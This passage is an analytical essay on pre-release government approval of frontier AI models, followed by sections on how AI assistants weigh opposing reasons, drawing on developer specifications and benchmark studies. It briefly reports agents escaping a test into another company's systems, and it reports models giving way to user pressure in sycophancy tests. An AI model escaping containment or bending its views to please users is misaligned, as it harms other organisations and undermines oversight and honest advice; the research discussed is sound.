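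Supporters also argue that developers' own checks miss serious faults. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach began during one of OpenAI's tests. Nat Purser, whose research institute favours compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that models become harder to oversee as they get more powerful.

Developers sometimes slow down voluntarily. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not think voluntary restraint is enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists his proposals for legislation, which include independent safety testing and government authority to block unsafe models.

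### The reasons against

Approval would delay the benefits of new models as well as the harms. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) calls the possible gains to humanity enormous. Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* quotes Daniel Castro, of a technology think tank, who warns that innovation could "move at the speed of Washington". Some of the delayed benefits would be improvements in safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects AI systems to be among the best defences against AI that other people build carelessly or misuse.

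People who want approval often admit that the government isn't ready to carry it out. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal office that tests models when companies volunteer them. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls for compulsory vetting but considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small to assess models systematically. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts the cost of an adequate version at $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set it up. Money may not be enough. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that the government can't just run the tests because they don't exist yet.

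The damage a weak agency could do depends on what happens when it misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework that would let the developer release the model anyway, in which case a slow agency would give little protection. If the developer had to wait for approval, a slow agency would lengthen the delay.

Approval might also protect the largest companies from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that such rules let companies with many lawyers shut out newcomers. A size threshold would partly address this. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the strictest tier of the July FRONTIER bill would cover only companies with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, which is roughly five companies.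 A similar threshold for approval would spare a small start-up, but not one that had grown large enough to compete with those five.

An American approval requirement would not bind developers abroad, who might catch up while American companies waited. Amodei estimates that the leading US companies' models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

The last objection is that officials could abuse the power to approve. The James Madison Institute worries that they could withhold approval to extract political concessions, and prefers voluntary testing. The Center for American Progress similarly worries that a president might hold back one company's model and clear a competitor's, but it wants Congress to pass a law with disclosure rules and access to the courts. They reach different conclusions because the Institute compares government approval with voluntary testing, while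 the Center compares it with the secret approvals already happening.

Most of these reasons combine a factual claim, which evidence could support or refute, with a judgement of value.

| Reason | What evidence could show | What depends on values |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders (for) | How often released models hurt people who never chose to use them, and how badly | How much worse a harm is when the victims never agreed to the risk |
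| Faults that developers miss (for) | How many of those faults outside reviewers would find | Very little |
| Delayed benefits (against) | How long reviews take, and what people would have done with the model meanwhile | Whether missing a benefit is as bad as suffering a harm |
| Limited capacity (against) | Whether the agency has the staff and tests it needs | Very little |
| Advantage to incumbents (against) | Whether fewer new companies enter the market | How much competition matters compared with safety |
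| Developers abroad (against) | How far behind they are, and how dangerous their models are | How much it matters which country leads |
| Abuse of power (against) | How often officials use approvals for other purposes | How much political control of a technology is acceptable |

Some facts raised in the debate have little bearing on the question. The Associated Press reports a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. This concern may help a bill pass, but someone could want AI to slow down and still not trust the government to approve models.

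### What a supporter gives up by conceding the point about foreign developers

Suppose a supporter is 75% confident that the law should require approval, but has thought only about American models. An opponent objects that the requirement would not bind developers abroad.

The objection is largely true. The United States could keep an unapproved Chinese model off its market, but it could not stop someone elsewhere from using that model to attack an American hospital. If the supporter promised that approval would protect Americans from every dangerous model, the supporter must withdraw that promise.

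The objection also counts against the more modest claim that the law should require approval. Approval can't prevent harm from foreign models, and it might let foreign developers catch up. But the objection gives no reason to doubt that reviewing American models helps prevent harm from those models. It should lower the supporter's credence, perhaps to 0.65, because the supporter had not allowed for foreign developers.

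Whether it should do more than that depends partly on the American lead. A 60-day review uses up about a third of a six-month lead, or about a sixth of a 12-month lead. But the delay doesn't accumulate. If every American model is released two months late and the company keeps working while it waits, the fifth model is two months late, not ten. The company's private lead over its foreign rivals might not shrink at all.

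So the supporter can keep the conclusion, but must explain what to do about foreign models. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to slow China down, and backs three bills Amodei favours. The supporter's case is also more vulnerable to the next objection. If reviews took six months instead of two, the longer delay and the foreign competition might together outweigh the case for approval, even if neither would alone.

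### What an opponent gives up by conceding that company tests miss faults

An opponent might be 75% confident that the law should not require approval, partly because companies already test their models. The James Madison Institute makes this point, noting that Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test their models before release since 2024. A supporter replies that company testing has missed serious faults.

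The opponent should accept that OpenAI's precautions failed, since its agents got out of a test and into another company's systems. That failure undercuts the argument that approval is unnecessary because companies already test their models, but it doesn't show that a government reviewer would have done better.

The breach is also an awkward example for a law about release, because Broadband Breakfast reports that the test used a model OpenAI had not released and so would not yet have needed approval for. The breach better supports a rule about internal use, like the one in the SAFE AI Act. The supporter can answer that a company that can't contain a model during a test will probably overlook dangers in the models it sells. That is reasonable, but stronger evidence would be a fault in a released model that the company missed and outside reviewers then found.

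After conceding the point, the opponent might lower their credence to 0.65. They can no longer say that companies' own tests are enough, so they need to propose another check, such as the licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act. They should also say how much better a government reviewer would have to be than the companies before they would support approval.

Neither concession decides the question, because neither tells us how much harm the reviews would prevent or what that would be worth.

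### Two people who weigh the same reasons differently

To compare the reasons, the supporter and the opponent need a common unit, such as a one-month delay to every new frontier model. Someone who gives a benefit a weight of 3 would accept a three-month delay to get it, and someone who gives a drawback a weight of 3 thinks it is as bad as a three-month delay. The figures in this example are invented, but a critic can question them because the unit defines what they mean.

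Suppose the two agree on these facts about the serious harm that frontier models would do to outsiders without approval:

- American models would cause 80 per cent of it.
- American models that the public can use would cause 50 per cent of it, and the other 30 per cent would come from models in use inside the companies.
- Reviewers would prevent half of the harm from publicly released American models, or 25 per cent of the total.

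That final figure already allows for the faults that developers miss, the agency's limited capacity and the foreign models beyond its reach, so giving each of those a separate weight would count them twice. Foreign developers still appear among the reasons against requiring approval, but only because they might catch up, which is a different effect.

The supporter would accept a delay of 24 months to prevent all the harm, so preventing a quarter of it is worth 6. The opponent would accept 12 months, so the same protection is worth 3. Their full weights are as follows:

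| Effect of requiring approval | Supporter | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Less harm to outsiders | +6 | +3 |
| Benefits arrive two months later | −2 | −2 |
| Incumbents gain an advantage | −0.5 | −1 |
| Foreign developers catch up | −1 | −1 |
| Officials may abuse the power | −0.5 | −1 |
| Total | +2 | −2 |

Both did the arithmetic correctly and considered the other's reasons. Most of the difference between their answers comes from the first row. The supporter's answer would change if the 24 months fell below 16, and the opponent's if the 12 months rose above 20.

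The other rows matter less than the amount of argument about them might suggest. The supporter would have to raise the weight on foreign developers catching up from 1 to over 3 before that alone changed the answer. The opponent could delete that row and still oppose approval by 4 to 3, so persuading the opponent that China is years behind would not change their answer by itself.

Evidence about the reviewers could change either person's mind. Both assumed that reviewers would prevent half of the harm from publicly released American models. The supporter should oppose approval too if reviewers would prevent less than a third of that harm, and the opponent should support it if they would prevent more than five-sixths. If the share is between those two fractions, the two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about the law.

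One way to get that evidence would be to give reviewers models with planted faults and count how many they find that the developer's own testers missed. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models might provide more. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026) describes a letter asking the Commerce Department for its technical evaluations and criteria. The answers could show whether officials had found anything that the company had not. A larger budget would be weaker evidence, because funding the tests would not prove that they worked. The Institute for Law & AI describes a draft bill that would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, within the range that the Federation of American Scientists proposed.

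The proposal could also be extended to models in use inside the companies. Reviewers could then reach all of the 80 per cent that comes from American models, and if the costs stayed the same, they would need to prevent only a little over half of it to win over the opponent. But the costs would probably rise, because companies would have to wait before using their own models for research.

The 24 and 12 months depend on how much harm each person expects, so they are not purely matters of value either. If the supporter learned that the expected harm was half what they had thought, their 24 should fall to 12, and they would oppose approval by 4 to 3. They would still have to judge how much delay is worth accepting to prevent a given amount of harm.

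Some people would reject these trades. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Someone who agrees with them might weigh the harm at hundreds of months, so a two-month delay would hardly matter. That person could still oppose an approval law if they thought it would officially approve models that nobody should build. Counting them simply as a "no" would group them with people who want less regulation.

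### Three answers to the question

A person or an AI assistant could answer the question in a few sentences. This answer only lists points:

> Government approval could protect the public from dangerous models, and companies have missed problems before. But it could also delay useful products, favour large companies and leave out foreign developers, and the government may lack the staff to do it well. Both sides have strong arguments, and the right approach depends on your priorities.

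This answer gives a verdict and ignores the reasons against it:

> Yes, the law should require approval. Nobody lets a drug company sell a new medicine just because the company says it is safe, and AI should be no different. Developers are racing each other, the people they put at risk have no say, and OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company.

This answer weighs the reasons:

> Governments should probably require approval of AI models before release (credence about 0.65). A serious fault can hurt people who never agreed to the risk, and companies racing each other have too little reason to look for one. Approval wouldn't stop dangerous models from abroad, so governments would need other measures too. It would also make everyone wait up to two months for each new model. Nobody knows yet how much of the serious harm from released models reviewers can prevent. The wait is worthwhile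 if it's about half. If it's less than a third, governments shouldn't require approval, and outside audits would be better.

| | Lists points | Ignores the cons | Weighs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a verdict | No | Yes | Yes |
| Grants reasons against its verdict | Has no verdict | No | Yes |
| Lets those reasons affect the answer | No | No | Yes, through its confidence, the extra measures and the threshold |
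| Names evidence that would change it | No | No | Yes |

Every point in the list may be true, but a reader who already knew them learns nothing about how they compare. The list's last sentence would fit almost any contested question. The one-sided answer at least makes a claim the reader can disagree with, but its comparison with medicines assumes that reviewers can test an AI model about as well as they can test a drug, which is one of the main points in dispute.

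The weighing answer could be just as good with the opposite verdict. An opponent of government approval could accept the same account of the harm and write: "Probably not, with a credence of about 0.65. Companies do miss serious faults, so the law should require outside audits. But reviewers would have to prevent more than five-sixths of the serious harm from released models to justify the delay and the added power for officials, and nobody has shown that they can." A reader could then ask both writers how long a delay they would accept to prevent that harm, and why.

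## How AI assistants handle opposing reasons in their answers

An assistant answering a contested question can mention the reasons on each side, weigh them and give a verdict, or do only some of these. Of the three sample answers about government approval, one only mentioned reasons and another gave a verdict without weighing the opposing reasons. An assistant can also weigh reasons without giving a verdict. If someone asks whether their country should legalise voluntary euthanasia, it might reply that sparing patients pain matters more if abuse is very rare, but that a law with weak safeguards would probably do more harm than good.

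Researchers can fairly easily count the reasons an assistant mentions and the verdicts it reaches. It is harder to observe whether the assistant weighs those reasons, because it can discuss an opposing reason at length and still give the answer it would have given anyway. A better test is to change the reason and ask again. For example, if the assistant is just as confident of the same answer however common the prompt says abuse is, its paragraph about abuse is an empty concession.

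This matters even before a user presses an objection, because someone who is satisfied with the first answer may never ask for another.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, also uses euthanasia as an example. When someone asks whether it should be legal, the assistant should generally describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. The assistant should still say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong, and on factual questions it should favour the positions with the strongest scientific support.

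When there are several significant views on a question, OpenAI wants the assistant to present the strongest arguments for each. The assistant should give each view attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how well the evidence supports it. This requires some weighing, but the two measures can conflict, since a popular view can be badly supported. The reader also has to infer the weights from how much space each view gets.

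That wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the rule has probably stayed much the same, because the main changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* concern other matters, such as how to handle false premises. The rule is only a default. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that users and developers can override most of the guidelines, so a student can ask for a one-sided speech for a debating club.

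Anthropic's rules for its assistant, Claude, are similar. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic asks Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. When asked, Claude should usually be able to make the best case for a view in terms that people who hold it would recognise. The word "unsolicited" seems to allow opinions that users ask for, but one of the character traits that Anthropic has used in training rules out personal opinions on subjects such as abortion and gun control.

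Claude's constitution, which sets out Anthropic's intentions for the model, also covers political disagreement. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the constitution's principle is to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and analytical rigour. Equal depth is harder to justify than equal rigour. If one side has five good arguments and the other has one, an answer that treats them in equal depth must either leave out good arguments or pad the weaker case. Anthropic also asks for factual accuracy, which should limit the padding.

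Neither company forbids weighing opposing reasons. An assistant could follow both sets of rules and still explain which objections to euthanasia are strongest and what evidence would weaken them.

### Whether answers mention the other side

Anthropic tests Claude with pairs of requests on the same subject from opposing political perspectives, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. In November 2025 the company used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. A Claude model then judged whether the two responses in each pair had similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

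Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 per cent for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. But the score measures whether a model treats two opposing requests alike, so a model can earn a high score by writing two equally one-sided essays, even if neither mentions an opposing reason.

Anthropic scored how often responses acknowledged opposing perspectives separately from their even-handedness. Opus 4.1 acknowledged them in 46 per cent of its responses, Sonnet 4.5 in 35, Grok 4 in 34 and Llama 4 in 31. Gemini and GPT-5 did so less often. Gemini had the best score for even-handedness and Llama the worst, but Gemini acknowledged opposing perspectives less often than Llama.

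A low score for opposing perspectives isn't always a fault. Some requests were for persuasive essays or funny stories, and someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want the other side's case. Leaving out opposing reasons is more serious when a user asks the model to evaluate the evidence. The overall percentages combine both kinds of request, so they don't show how often models left out reasons that the user needed.

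Neither score measures how well a response weighs opposing reasons. For opposing perspectives, the grader looked for statements with "however" and "although", and for direct presentations of opposing views. An "although" clause can be an empty concession, and Xie's students found an argument more persuasive when it had such a concession. The even-handedness score could even be lower when responses weigh the reasons well. If research supports one policy much better than its rival, an accurate pair of responses will differ in the strength of their evidence, and the grader checks for that difference.

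As graders, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same judgement of even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for human graders in a similar exercise. That suggests the models apply Anthropic's standard consistently, but the standard does not cover weighing the reasons for and against.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The update gives no score for opposing perspectives, so it doesn't show whether these models acknowledge the other side more often than the earlier ones did.

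### Whether models take a side

How often a model gives a verdict depends heavily on what the user asks it to do. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) introduced the No-Consensus Benchmark, about 900 questions on which they expected people to disagree. The questions range from whether there are parallel universes to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Where the researchers had data on people's answers, they generally kept only questions on which no answer got more than 70 per cent of responses.

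One study tested five models, all from 2024 or earlier, in several roles. A model might answer a contested question itself, judge two responses that argued for opposite sides, or judge a debate between two copies of a model. In every role it could choose a neutral option, such as "debatable" or a tie. The models were generally most neutral when they answered the question themselves, and took a side much more often when they compared two responses directly or judged a debate. As judges, they favoured watching sport on television because it is convenient, and tended to answer "no" to scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary infections.

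Radharapu and colleagues suggest that the neutrality of the direct answers may be a facade. That would be worrying, because developers use models as judges when they train other models, so a judge's preferences could affect answers that look neutral. But a judge can prefer a response without agreeing with it, just as a teacher can give a higher mark to the better of two essays and disagree with both. The researchers found that judges took the quality of the reasoning into account. However, how often a judge declared a tie hardly depended on which models had been debating, which suggests that much of the result came from the judge.

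The neutral direct answers also depended on the options offered. In an early trial without an explicit neutral option, GPT-4o often picked a side. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model gives a verdict when it has a clear way to avoid one. A model that answers "debatable" may have weighed the reasons and found them closely balanced, or may not have considered them.

Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, found almost no neutral answers to a different kind of prompt. They tested six models on ten topics, including abortion, the French Revolution and gravity. The share of answers that avoided both "yes" and "no" ranged from 0 to 0.11 across topics, models and settings, and was usually zero. This share includes refusals as well as balanced discussions.

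However, every prompt stated the user's own belief and then asked for a yes or no with a brief explanation. The low figures therefore show only that models usually give the kind of answer the user requests. The models might answer differently if someone just asked what to think about abortion.

A yes or no can also be the result of careful weighing. Some prompts asked whether abortion was "totally justified" and others whether it was "totally unjustified". Someone who thinks abortion is justified in some cases and not in others should say "no" to both.

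Half of the prompts asked the model to focus on reasons supporting the user's view, or on reasons challenging it. Without that request, the models' answers matched the user's belief between 43 and 57 per cent of the time, depending on the topic. Under the study's design, the figure would be 50 per cent if the belief had no effect. With the request, the verdict favoured the requested side between 63 and 84 per cent of the time. Asking for reasons on one side therefore often changed the verdict too, even on matters of fact.

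People can list the reasons against their own view without giving it up. The models may have treated the request as an instruction to argue for one side, which would be reasonable for some of these prompts. But a user who wanted to hear only the objections, and also wanted an honest verdict, could easily get one based on the objections alone. Adas and colleagues also noticed that the explanations on topics of opinion tended to be selective, giving arguments for the chosen answer and often omitting opposing views.

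### Whether opposing reasons affect the verdict

Medicine is a good field for studying how reasons are weighed because doctors must often make recommendations when the reasons conflict. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against the patient's will. Holding the patient would serve their medical interests and prevent harm, while letting them leave would respect their autonomy and be more just. The researchers gave every case to 12 models, ten times each, and to 25 doctors in the United States, once each.

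The researchers measured mentions with a score called coverage. For each option, they calculated the share of the values favouring it that the answer discussed, then averaged the two shares. If an answer about the psychiatric patient discusses both values in favour of holding the patient but only one of the two against, autonomy, its coverage is (1 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.75. Average coverage across the models was 0.86, so they usually discussed most of the values on both sides.

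A second score, emphasis, measures how many of an answer's sentences discuss a value, rather than just whether the answer mentions it. The average was only 0.61. Chandak and colleagues suggest that models may devote more of their answers to the values behind the option they chose. That is plausible, but the average can't show it, because an answer that scores 0.92 for one side and 0.30 for the other has the same average as one that scores 0.61 for both.

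Even if the models write more about the winning side, they aren't necessarily weighing the reasons badly. Someone explaining a recommendation naturally spends longer on the reasons for it. A reason's weight also has little to do with its length. "You had a serious bleed last month" is one short sentence, but it was enough to defeat the advice to take the stroke tablet.

In 82 per cent of the cases, a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten. The doctors disagreed much more with each other, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70 per cent of them chose the same option. When the researchers stopped telling the models to choose, about 99 per cent of responses still recommended one of the two options. This may be because the models were playing the role of an experienced doctor advising a patient.

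A model that repeats the same recommendation may still be weighing reasons, since a doctor with settled priorities would also repeat the same advice. But a repeated recommendation can't show whether the model detected that a case was close. A good adviser who narrowly favours one option should say that the other is nearly as good, and the researchers recorded the model's choice but not its confidence.

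They did, however, change the reasons. With three of the models, they first reworded the sentences about values while keeping the meaning, and fewer than 9 per cent of recommendations changed, compared with 3 per cent when they asked again with no changes. They then reversed the ethical content of those sentences, as if a patient who had refused a treatment now wanted it, and 23 per cent of recommendations changed.

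This is better evidence of weighing than a count of mentions, because it shows that the content of the reasons affected some recommendations. It doesn't show that the effect was the right size. Some unchanged recommendations may have had enough other support, while others perhaps should have been reversed. A closer test would be to strengthen one opposing reason in steps, recording when the recommendation changes and the model's confidence at each step.

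The researchers also estimated how much weight each model gave to each value. They marked an option +1 if it promoted a value, −1 if it violated it and 0 if it did neither, and took the difference between the two options. They then looked for the weights that best fitted the model's choices:

log-odds of choosing the first option = sum of (weight × difference) over the four values

A model gets a high weight for autonomy if its answers repeatedly favour the patient's wishes over other values. As a percentage of all the weights, the doctors' combined weight for autonomy was 43.7 per cent, while the weights for four of the models, including GPT 5.2 and Grok 4, were between 6.1 and 12.8 per cent. Most of the other models differed from the doctors' overall priorities no more than individual doctors did.

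Because these weights come from choices, they can reveal a priority that isn't apparent in the written answers. A model can discuss autonomy respectfully in every case and still almost never choose the option that favors it. But the weights depend on how people marked the options. When other doctors marked them, the most important value stayed the same for only six of the 12 models, although the models furthest from the doctors mostly remained so. The method also gives each value one weight for all 50 cases, but if Dancy is right about reasons, a patient's wishes may count for much more in one case than in another.

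### Why models agree about AI risk

AI models' estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe vary much less than people's do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports estimates from 241 models of the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent were between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent.

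In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question. Their median answer was 5 per cent, but the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which removes some random variation but can explain only a small part of the difference.

The models' agreement on about 10 per cent is less impressive than the same agreement among 241 people who had studied the question separately, because developers train the models on much of the same text and use similar methods to shape their answers. That text may include the survey and other published estimates. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18 per cent of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements.

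The study also measured the models' numerical verdicts, not how they handled reasons. The prompt required a probability, a range, the most likely cause and a brief justification. One model could recall a familiar figure and write a plausible paragraph to justify it. Another could reach the same figure by weighing the difficulty of controlling advanced AI against the chance that people would notice problems in time, and the two answers would look alike.

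More reasoning made little difference to the estimates, though at the highest setting it raised the top of the models' ranges by 2.7 percentage points. The estimates may have changed little because the models were recalling a number, or because the extra considerations roughly cancelled out. More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0 per cent for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13.2 per cent at the highest. Price is a rough guide to capability, so more capable models may be drawing on something the others miss, or they may just have learned from different text.

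Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. An easier test would be to ask the models to assume that researchers had found a reliable way to control advanced AI, since 88 per cent of their answers named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause of a catastrophe. Estimates based on weighing reasons should then fall considerably. If they stayed near 10 per cent, the reasons in the explanations probably had little to do with the number.

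Even a well-founded estimate would not settle a question about AI policy. Two assistants could both put the risk at 10 per cent and still disagree about government approval, as the supporter and the opponent did. Researchers who want to find out how assistants weigh reasons about such a law would have to vary the length of the delay or the share of harm that reviewers prevent, and see whether the recommendation changes.

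### Whether an assistant should give a verdict at all

Developers want assistants to withhold verdicts mainly because of the influence an assistant could have. OpenAI regards forming opinions as a core part of human autonomy, and Anthropic thinks a model that argues more persuasively for one side fails to respect the user's independence. Scale makes the problem worse because an assistant could argue for euthanasia to millions of people in private, whereas critics can reply publicly to a newspaper columnist who does so. On AI policy, developers also have a conflict of interest, since they may have to obey the law the user is asking about.

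An assistant that gives no verdict still influences people through its choice of reasons and their order. OpenAI counts selective emphasis, omitting viewpoints and refusing to discuss controversial topics as possible ways of steering a user. A verdict stated openly may be easier to resist than a slanted list of reasons. If an assistant says it supports government approval because a two-month delay is worth accepting to prevent the harm, a user who thinks the delay is too long knows where they disagree. This argument is weaker for users who would just adopt the verdict, and many people who ask an assistant for its opinion may be hoping to do that.

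A related worry is that people's opinions will become more alike. Kauk warns that models may convey a consensus on AI risk that doesn't exist among humans. Chandak and colleagues worry about a hospital or service that relies on one model. They found no significant difference between how much priorities varied among the 12 models and among the doctors, but each patient would normally get advice from only one model. A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can look for another doctor, but asking the same model again is likely to produce the same advice.

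Withholding verdicts wouldn't necessarily stop people from learning to see a question in the same way, since every assistant might list the same four reasons and tell users that the answer depends on their priorities. Reporting the disagreement would help more. An assistant that puts AI risk at 10 per cent can add that researchers' estimates ranged from almost zero to well over 50 per cent. Chandak and colleagues also discuss consulting several models with different priorities, but choosing the models and deciding how to combine their advice would also require value judgements.

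One argument for giving verdicts is that some people have to act. A patient's daughter who must decide today whether to agree to a treatment asks because she already knows there are reasons on both sides, so a list of them leaves her with the hardest part of the decision. Defenders of neutrality can reply that this part is hers to do. In an example from OpenAI, someone asks whether to leave their partner, and the approved response is to tell them that only they can decide and then ask when things started to change.

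That seems right for a relationship the assistant knows almost nothing about. It is less convincing for a public question such as euthanasia, where the user may lack facts that the assistant can supply. Someone who doesn't know how often similar laws have led to abuse will make little progress by examining their feelings.

The other complaint about neutrality is that it creates false balance by making a weak case look as good as a strong one. Adas and colleagues class the question of whether human activity is the main cause of climate change as a matter of opinion, but an answer that gave both sides equal support would misinform the user. Developers can reply that their rules already address this problem, since OpenAI tells its models to follow the evidence on factual questions and Anthropic asks for accuracy on any topic.

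The reply works only if the assistant can tell which questions are contested, and people disagree about that too. Radharapu and colleagues admit that some people would object to classing "Were Adam and Eve real historical figures?" as a question without a consensus. They also accept that a model shouldn't be neutral on every question that divides people, so a developer that wants to avoid taking sides must still decide where neutrality applies. Many questions also combine facts with values. Whether to legalise euthanasia is contested, but evidence could show whether a particular country's law has led to more deaths without consent.

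The objections to giving verdicts are strongest where the answer depends mainly on how much someone values one thing compared with another. These objections give an assistant little reason to avoid the other parts of weighing reasons. It can decline to say whether a country should legalise euthanasia and still correct a false claim about the law abroad, point out that an objection applies only to a bill with weak safeguards, and say which evidence matters most. It can also make its answer conditional on how much abuse the user would accept.

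A conditional answer can be slanted too, because the assistant chooses the conditions. For example, an answer about assisted dying whose only condition is the rate of abuse leaves out people who think doctors should never help a patient to die, however good the safeguards. The assistant should say that its comparison assumes these people are wrong, and give their reasons.

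## How AI assistants respond when a user presses an objection

An assistant can weigh the reasons well in its first answer and still leave one out. The sample answer that supported government approval of AI models, with a credence of about 0.65, mentioned the two-month wait and dangerous models from abroad. It didn't mention that officials might withhold approval from companies they dislike. Suppose a user raises this objection. It is true and counts against the law, but assume it isn't strong enough to defeat the conclusion.

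### Four possible responses

The assistant can deny the objection. It can also concede the objection and then keep its answer unchanged, become less confident in the answer, or give the answer up.

| Response | Reasonable when | A fault when |
|---|---|---|
| Deny the objection | Never, because it is correct | Always |
| Concede it with the same confidence | The answer already allowed for the point, or the point is too slight to matter | The point is new and has some weight, so the concession is empty |
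| Concede it with less confidence | The point is new and has some weight | The answer already allowed for the point, or confidence falls by far too much or too little |
| Concede it and give up the answer | Never, because the other reasons still support the answer | Always |

The same objection could fairly change the answer of an assistant whose credence was only 0.52, because it would be decisive for that assistant.

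A user can seldom tell from one reply whether the assistant has made a mistake. "Good point, but I still think governments should require approval" could be a sound reply or an empty concession. The user could judge better by knowing how confident the assistant was in its conclusion before and after the objection.

A user who repeats an objection more angrily has given no new reason, so the assistant should not lower its credence again. If it lowered its credence to 0.6 when the user first objected, then drops to 0.55 and 0.5 as the user repeats the objection, it is counting the same reason three times.

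*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) has separate rules for holding a position under pressure and for revising it when the evidence changes. In its example, a team lead is convinced that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, and the assistant says the missed deadline doesn't prove it. The assistant should keep its view if the team lead replies "I need you to take my side", but change it if the team lead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it was deliberate. Another rule requires the assistant to hold the evidence on each side to comparable standards, so it shouldn't dismiss records that suggest the colleague was overworked.

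One study tested eight recent models in 390 simulated conversations, each with five user messages designed to elicit sycophancy, the tendency to give a user's view more weight than its support warrants. An AI judge found that the models gave way to pressure in 33 per cent of the conversations on average, and weighed the evidence unfairly in 18 per cent. The judge cited 94 per cent of the failures after the model's first reply, so a test that stopped there would have missed most of them. No model broke the rule about revising its view, which is mildly encouraging, but the scenarios may have made the rule easy to follow.

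### Whether models weigh arguments or count them

If a model weighed arguments instead of only counting them, its answer would sometimes favor a side with one strong argument over a side with three weak ones.

Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, took 107 disputed issues in American life, and about 1,000 human-written arguments about them, from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. They asked models for a stance on each issue, first without any arguments and then with arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both. Five models were tested on every issue and four more on the ten most divisive. The models generally moved towards the side with more arguments, and moved further when that side's share was larger.

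In a typical result, Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly between yes and no over repeated runs when asked, with no arguments supplied, whether to take down historic statues. It opposed removal 97 per cent of the time when given only arguments against it, but only 59 per cent of the time when given three arguments against and one in favour.

This behavior could come from either counting arguments or weighing them, since three reasons usually outweigh one if all are about equally strong. MillStone varied the number of arguments on each side but not their strength, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

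One result is hard to explain if the model simply counts arguments. Llama 3.1 405B condemned the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, every time it was given only arguments against the law. When it was given one argument in favour and three against, it condemned the law only 6.7 per cent of the time. The model may have treated the argument in favour as much stronger than the others. Or it may already have tended to support the law, so that one argument in favour was enough to return it to its usual answer.

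Arguments can also make a model take a side when it otherwise wouldn't. Claude Opus 4 declined to give a stance on gun control in 83 per cent of its answers when the prompt contained no arguments. Once the prompt included arguments, it stopped refusing on the issues it had tended to avoid, even if each side had the same number. A user who pastes in a few arguments may therefore get a verdict that the developer wanted the model to withhold.

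Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, each with at least one dissenting judge. Four models wrote short submissions for each side. Twenty judge models, some of them the same model with a different reasoning setting, then read one submission from each side and chose a winner. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also a writer and a judge, counted the separate arguments in every submission.

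The number of arguments helped predict the verdicts of 12 of the 20 judges. Ten tended to favour the side with more arguments, and two, both versions of Gemini 3 Pro, the side with fewer.

These effects were small. When the two sides made different numbers of arguments, the side with more won between 43 and 59 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. A judge that only counted arguments would have chosen that side every time. The number of arguments may also reflect the strength of the case, because a side with a better case often has more good points to make. Even a judge that weighed the arguments perfectly might therefore tend to favour the longer list. People also disagree about what counts as one argument: two research assistants counted the arguments in 50 submissions and reached the same number only once.

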